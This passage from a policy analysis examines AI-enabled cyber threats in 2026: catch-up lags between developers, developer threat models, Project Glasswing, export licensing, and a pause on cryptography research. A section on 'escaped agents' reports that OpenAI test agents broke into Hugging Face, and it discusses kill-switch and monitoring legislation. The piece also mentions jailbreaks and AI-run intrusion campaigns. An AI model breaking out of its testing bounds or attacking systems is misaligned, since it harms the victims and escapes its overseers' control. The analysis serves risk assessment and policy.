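**Stronger chip controls.** Tighter controls would probably come too late to change the dates for the November models. The United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Chinese developers have stayed four to seven months behind despite this seven-to-one disadvantage, though the real disadvantage could be smaller because some of the computing power they use may be outside China. The controls' effect should grow over time, because the computing power added worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months, and a country that can't buy its share falls further behind with each doubling. Controls imposed now might therefore delay the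 models of 2028 more than those of 2027.

**Theft of weights.** A successful theft reduces d to almost nothing for the thief. A service that copied a November model in December and took a month to set it up could use it in January 2027, before the start of China's range in the table. The thief would want to keep the copy secret, so nobody else's date would change. If somebody published the stolen weights, states and contractors could have them within days, and even the novice's wait would begin several months sooner.

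**A slowdown by the leading developers** would not delay anyone trying to match the November models, because those models already exist. It might help followers close the gap. It could delay abilities that nobody has demonstrated yet. If the leaders took three months longer to reach the next level and followers stayed the same distance behind, followers would also get there three months later. This assumes that followers learn from the leaders, by distillation or by seeing what is possible. Followers who worked independently would get there on their original schedule, so their lag would be shorter.

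If developers kept finished models private, analysts who counted from release dates would underestimate how long followers take to catch up. For example, if a developer finished a model in January and released it in June, an open-weight equal released in July would appear one month behind when it was really six. Any thief would also have five more months in which the stolen model was better than anything on sale.

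### Why the first public case comes late

A case becomes public only after somebody notices the intrusion, works out that an AI system did it, identifies the model and decides to publish. Suppose actor i first uses an ability at time tᵢ and the public learns of it after a delay cᵢ. The first case happens at the smallest tᵢ, and the first public case appears at the smallest tᵢ + cᵢ. Since cᵢ is never negative, the second date can't be earlier than the first, and the two are equal only if the public learns of the first use immediately.

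The first use of an ability and the first public case may involve different kinds of actor. For example, an intelligence service might start using a model to build exploits in October 2026 and stay hidden for 18 months, while a careless criminal starts in January 2027 and gets caught in two weeks. The criminal's case would become public first. An analyst who mistook it for the first use would date the ability three months too late, and would probably conclude that criminals had the ability before states did.

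The known delays vary widely. Anthropic could read GTG-1002's requests but still published two months after it noticed the campaign. The OALABS hacker used models released in late 2025, but the report didn't appear until June 2026, and only because somebody gave the firm a copy of the hacker's working directory. Uren describes a campaign against Fortinet network devices that began in February 2026. Early reports described it as a simple password leak, and by late June investigators had found an operation with many more targets. Even after a victim notices an intrusion, investigators can take months to learn what kind of attack it was.

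CrowdStrike needed only days in South Korea because the attacker was so careless. Nathan Lambert was right when he noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, but the campaign in South Korea had already used the model by then. Most of the well-documented cases come from similar carelessness or from a provider's logs. A careful service that runs GLM-5.3 on its own server avoids such mistakes and leaves no provider logs, so its delay is likely to be longer than any in this record.

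## How governments and developers use threat models

Developers and governments have acted on estimates of who could reproduce an AI-run attack and how soon. In 2026 they withheld models, cut off foreign users, warned company boards and asked researchers to stop work. Each decision relied on a threat model, which is a structured account of who might do what harm, by what steps and with what resources. Officials did not always publish these threat models.

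### The parts of a threat model

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains how AI developers build threat models. Developers usually start with the worst outcomes, drawing on past disasters such as NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017. They then write scenarios that could lead to those outcomes, stating who the attacker is, what the attacker already has and which targets are in scope. They lay out the attack as a "kill chain", the steps an intruder must complete in order, often using MITRE's catalogue of attack methods.

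The South Korean bank breaches show what the parts look like when filled in:

| Part | Question | The South Korean case |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who attacks, and how skilled are they? | A Chinese speaker who wanted money and had some technical skill |
| Target | What do they attack, and how well protected is it? | Poorly protected side systems at banks and other lenders |
| Steps | What do they have to do, in what order? | Scan many firms, get in through weak points, copy out customers' data |
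| Resources | What do they need? | A free harness, a cheap model, ordinary servers |
| Harm | What is the damage? | Data on at least 68,000 people, useful for loan scams |

Next, developers look for the bottleneck, the step that stops most attackers. In September 2025, that step would have been building the harness. Artex removed that bottleneck within a year, which shows why the Frontier Model Forum tells developers to keep updating their threat models.

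Developers' threat models are weakest in their coverage of attackers. According to the Forum, they concentrate on unskilled attackers and generally leave out skilled groups that work for states, although those could do the most harm. The Forum suggests this is because such groups gain less from AI at first and may pay more attention to international norms. The second reason is hard to reconcile with GTG-1002 or the ConnectWise breach. Judging actors by skill may also be a mistake. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared a year of real cases with MITRE's catalogue and found patterns that cast doubt on technical sophistication as a measure of how dangerous an attacker is.

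### From a threat model to a test and a threshold

Evaluators design tests around the step that holds attackers back. If attackers get stuck on writing exploits, for example, evaluators give the model flaws to exploit and compare the result with what people can do using existing tools. Developers often test a model before adding safeguards to see its full ability, then again with safeguards on, and once more close to release.

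A threshold says in advance what result would require action. The simplest kind uses the computing power that went into training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A threshold for risk itself would be the most direct, but nobody can estimate the risk reliably. Most developers therefore set thresholds for capability, and these differ a good deal, as the Forum's list from February 2026 shows:

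| Company | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Let a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks |
| Meta (first of three) | Break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without help |
| Microsoft ("high") | Give a person of low to medium skill meaningful help with a highly disruptive attack |
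| OpenAI ("high") | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the finding and exploiting of useful flaws |

A model could cross Amazon's threshold without crossing Meta's. Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" also leave the final decision to the company. The Forum admits that nobody has settled how much evidence is enough.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) tries to replace some of that judgement with numbers. It describes nine kinds of attack and estimates how a model's benchmark scores would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm follows. In simplified form, the expected harm per year is

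R = N × f × p × H,

where N is the number of attackers, f the attacks each makes in a year, p the chance that an attack succeeds and H the harm from each success. A model that raised N, f and p by half would make the expected harm about 3.4 times as large (1.5³ ≈ 3.4), even if no single attack became any worse. A threshold based only on the most sophisticated attack would miss this. But the estimates come partly from a Delphi study, in which experts give their own figures and revise them after seeing the group's, so the results are only as good as the experts' guesses.

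### Project Glasswing

Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. It therefore withheld the model from the public and gave it to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic (2026) announced this effort, Project Glasswing, on 7 April, with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. About 50 organisations soon had access, and Anthropic added roughly 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

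By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Repairs were much slower. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that Anthropic had by then told open-source projects about 1,596 flaws, of which the projects had fixed 97, or 6 per cent. Aspen Digital writes that some of the software's maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

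The backlog then grew. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks software flaws, counts 37,966 reported findings by early November, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September, while only 15 had been fixed. About 200 findings had therefore been fixed when the release of GLM-5.3's weights, around the start of that month, ended most of the head start.

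The figure of 217 probably understates what the project achieved, because partners can repair their own products without an entry in Anthropic's public record. Not all the findings are worth fixing. VulnCheck found 1,654 duplicates, and curl's maintainers did not accept 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities. Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws in Anthropic's findings that have an official catalogue number. The project may have fixed the dangerous ones in time, or most may never have been very dangerous.

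A longer head start would have helped open-source projects little without more people to check and repair the code. In July, the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house for reported flaws. Aspen Digital welcomes it but notes that the published plans do not explain how it will check or prioritize patches.

### The June 2026 licence requirement

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to review a new frontier model before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Aspen Digital attributes the decision to a reported jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. On that account, the threat was a foreign attacker who rented the model and used a jailbreak to make it help with an attack.

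Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched off both models for everybody. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, once Anthropic had added safeguards.

The requirement's benefits seem small relative to the disruption it caused. It closed one route to one company's models. Four days after it began, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a weaker model that anyone could download. Once the restrictions ended, Anthropic published tests of the same jailbreak on less capable models already on sale, which Aspen Digital reads as an indirect challenge to the ban. Defenders also lost time. SC Media cites a Reuters report that CISA began scanning government systems with Mythos shortly after the restrictions ended. The strongest argument for the requirement is that it got Anthropic to improve its safeguards, but officials might have gotten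 the same improvements by asking for them.

They seem to have done so with OpenAI, which reportedly agreed in late June to a controlled release of GPT-5.6 until CAISI had cleared it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models without announcing it.

### The September advisory and the House recommendations

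In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation, an accusation that China rejects. The advisory does not compel anyone to act, and no published data show that distillation fell because of it. The large drop that Anthropic reported in October came from its own safeguards.

Two House committees drew on the advisory for their November report, which followed a seven-month investigation. The report mainly concerns the use of Chinese open-weight models in American products, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

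The House Homeland Security Committee compares the threat to the one posed by Huawei. Another House committee warned in 2012 that the Chinese company's equipment endangered American networks, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The Homeland Security Committee argues that an AI model would be even harder to remove, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

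*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main items among the committees' twelve recommendations. The committees want an American programme to develop open-weight models, a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists a product's components. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and have the government test Chinese models systematically. Other proposals concern sharing threat information and penalising companies that extract American models.

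Most of these measures would protect American users from the models they run. They would do little about foreign attackers, who can download GLM-5.3 no matter which models American companies such as Airbnb use. Better threat information and regular testing could help against attackers, since testing would show sooner when an open-weight model had reached a dangerous level. The ban on Chinese models in critical infrastructure could hurt defenders, who sometimes need such a model, as Hugging Face did after its break-in. The order in which the government adopted the recommendations would therefore matter, because defenders would need an American open-weight model of similar quality before the ban took effect.

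### The request to pause cryptography research

The most secretive of these decisions concerns encryption. VandeHei reports that from the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results.

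Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, says all three companies complied. Anthropic had been waiting since October, and Google's research had almost stopped in November. The NSA was also considering permanent rules under which people in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see important findings first, and companies would limit customers' ability to look for weaknesses. It was unclear whether these rules would become legal requirements or who would enforce them.

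In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but they did not mention a pause. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

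A pause makes some sense if theft is the quickest way for China to get the results. China can't steal a result that doesn't exist yet, and a mathematical result is easier to copy than a model's weights because it is far smaller. But Chinese researchers could make the same discovery with their own models, so the pause can delay China by no more than the time that would take. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. On those figures, the pause had used up about two-thirds of the American lead. The lag in hacking is probably longer, at four to seven months, but nobody has published an estimate for cryptography.

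Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI similarly cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. Sam Altman nevertheless said that the government should decide who sees such work and when.

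Restricting the details of a known weakness gives defenders time to replace what it affects, but pausing the search for further weaknesses leaves them not knowing what else to replace. The NSA's public call to adopt post-quantum encryption is therefore likely to do more good than the pause. Google and Mozilla have already sped up their own moves to it.

### British warnings to defenders

Britain has relied more on warnings than on restrictions, since it has no leading developer to restrict. In a March 2026 report, the National Cyber Security Centre warned defenders to prepare before AI models improved. The report found that the best public models got past the halfway point of a simulated attack. Woodward and Rogoyski write that such models had made almost no progress eighteen months earlier, and that a full attempt now cost about £65. The models still did badly at tasks such as reverse engineering,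 which means working out how a program functions without its source code.

They had little time, because Mythos Preview completed a full simulated attack the next month. On 22 June the cybersecurity agencies of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (the Five Eyes intelligence alliance) told company boards to act in "months, not years".

A warning is easy to issue and cuts off no one's access, but it works only if its readers have the money and staff to respond. The British agencies have offered some practical help. The National Cyber Security Centre published questions for organisations to ask before they use AI to look for flaws in their own networks, and the AI Security Institute described using AI agents to find mistakes in its own cloud settings at fairly low cost. We don't know whether companies have repaired their systems faster as a result, and the rise in American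 repair times is not encouraging.

### Responses to the escaped agents

The threat models behind these decisions all assume an attacker who wants to do harm. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were software that OpenAI was testing, and neither a licence for foreign users nor a ban on Chinese models would have prevented the break-in. Chatham House, a British research institute, criticised governments for focusing on who may have AI models and giving too little thought to what the models do. It wanted Britain to build on the AI Security Institute's ability to test them.

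American legislators responded with two bills on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to slow or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. The Frontier Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Monitoring would have helped more in July than the ability to shut a model down, which would have been little use until someone knew it was needed. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in.

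The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. Since August, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers the kind of testing in which these accidents happened.

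Woodward and Rogoyski think the remedy is mostly practical. Any organisation can learn to contain the agents it runs, even if it could never train a frontier model.

### Criticisms and replies

Developers supply much of the evidence for these threat models, and they can profit from alarm. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the leading companies need enormous investment. They describe some of the companies' announcements as "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", an old sales technique. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and says Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws. Chatham House reports that some cynics accused OpenAI of raising a false alarm over Hugging Face.

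The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, concedes in *The AI Security Landscape* that such risks are easy to sensationalise, but says that attackers linked to several states already use AI agents. Its members share the commercial motive to exaggerate, so evidence from outsiders is a better reply. British government testers confirmed that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack, and Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI did. Alarm can also harm a company, since Mythos's reported abilities helped bring about the June restrictions. The commercial motive is a good reason to doubt counts that only Anthropic can check, such as the number of flaws found, but a weaker reason to doubt abilities that others have tested.

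Secret evidence is a harder problem. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the companies named no affected algorithm. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own statement, but in a joint statement that day, it and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Outsiders cannot tell whether these descriptions conflict. The House report has a classified annex, and Schneier complains that Anthropic will not release the details behind its Glasswing figures.

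Naming a weak algorithm or an unpatched flaw would show attackers where to look, but that risk justifies only a delay in publishing the technical details, not concealing that the government has blocked a model or why. VandeHei broadly approves of the NSA's role but likens it to "a secret regulatory regime". Independent experts sworn to secrecy could check the evidence and publish a judgement without the details, much as the AI Security Institute does when it tests unreleased models.

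The June requirement also cut off allied businesses and governments, which had no contractual remedy. The proposed rules on cryptography could repeat the problem on a smaller scale, because American AI companies employ many foreign specialists, and some cryptographers might no longer be able to read their own work. The government did exempt trusted partners within two weeks and end the requirement within three, but allies cannot count on a quick exemption when planning their defences. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allies negotiate guaranteed access in advance and keep open-weight models in reserve.

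Restricting one model leaves others with similar abilities available. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, advertises a system that combines several models as offering frontier ability "without the risk of export controls", because it can switch to another model if a government restricts one. Drew Dennison of the security firm Semgrep told SC Media that limiting access to the leading models "doesn't touch what's already sitting on a GPU somewhere". Srinivas Mukkamala, who runs the security firm Securin, said that open-weight models match the frontier within a few weeks. In hacking, the lag has been four months or more, but he is right that it is shorter than the time it takes to write most laws.

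A restriction that lasts only until others catch up can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time. Mythos Preview's restricted release gave them almost five months. In that time, open-source projects fixed about 200 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Paying more people to fix flaws would have raised that number without cutting off any ally.
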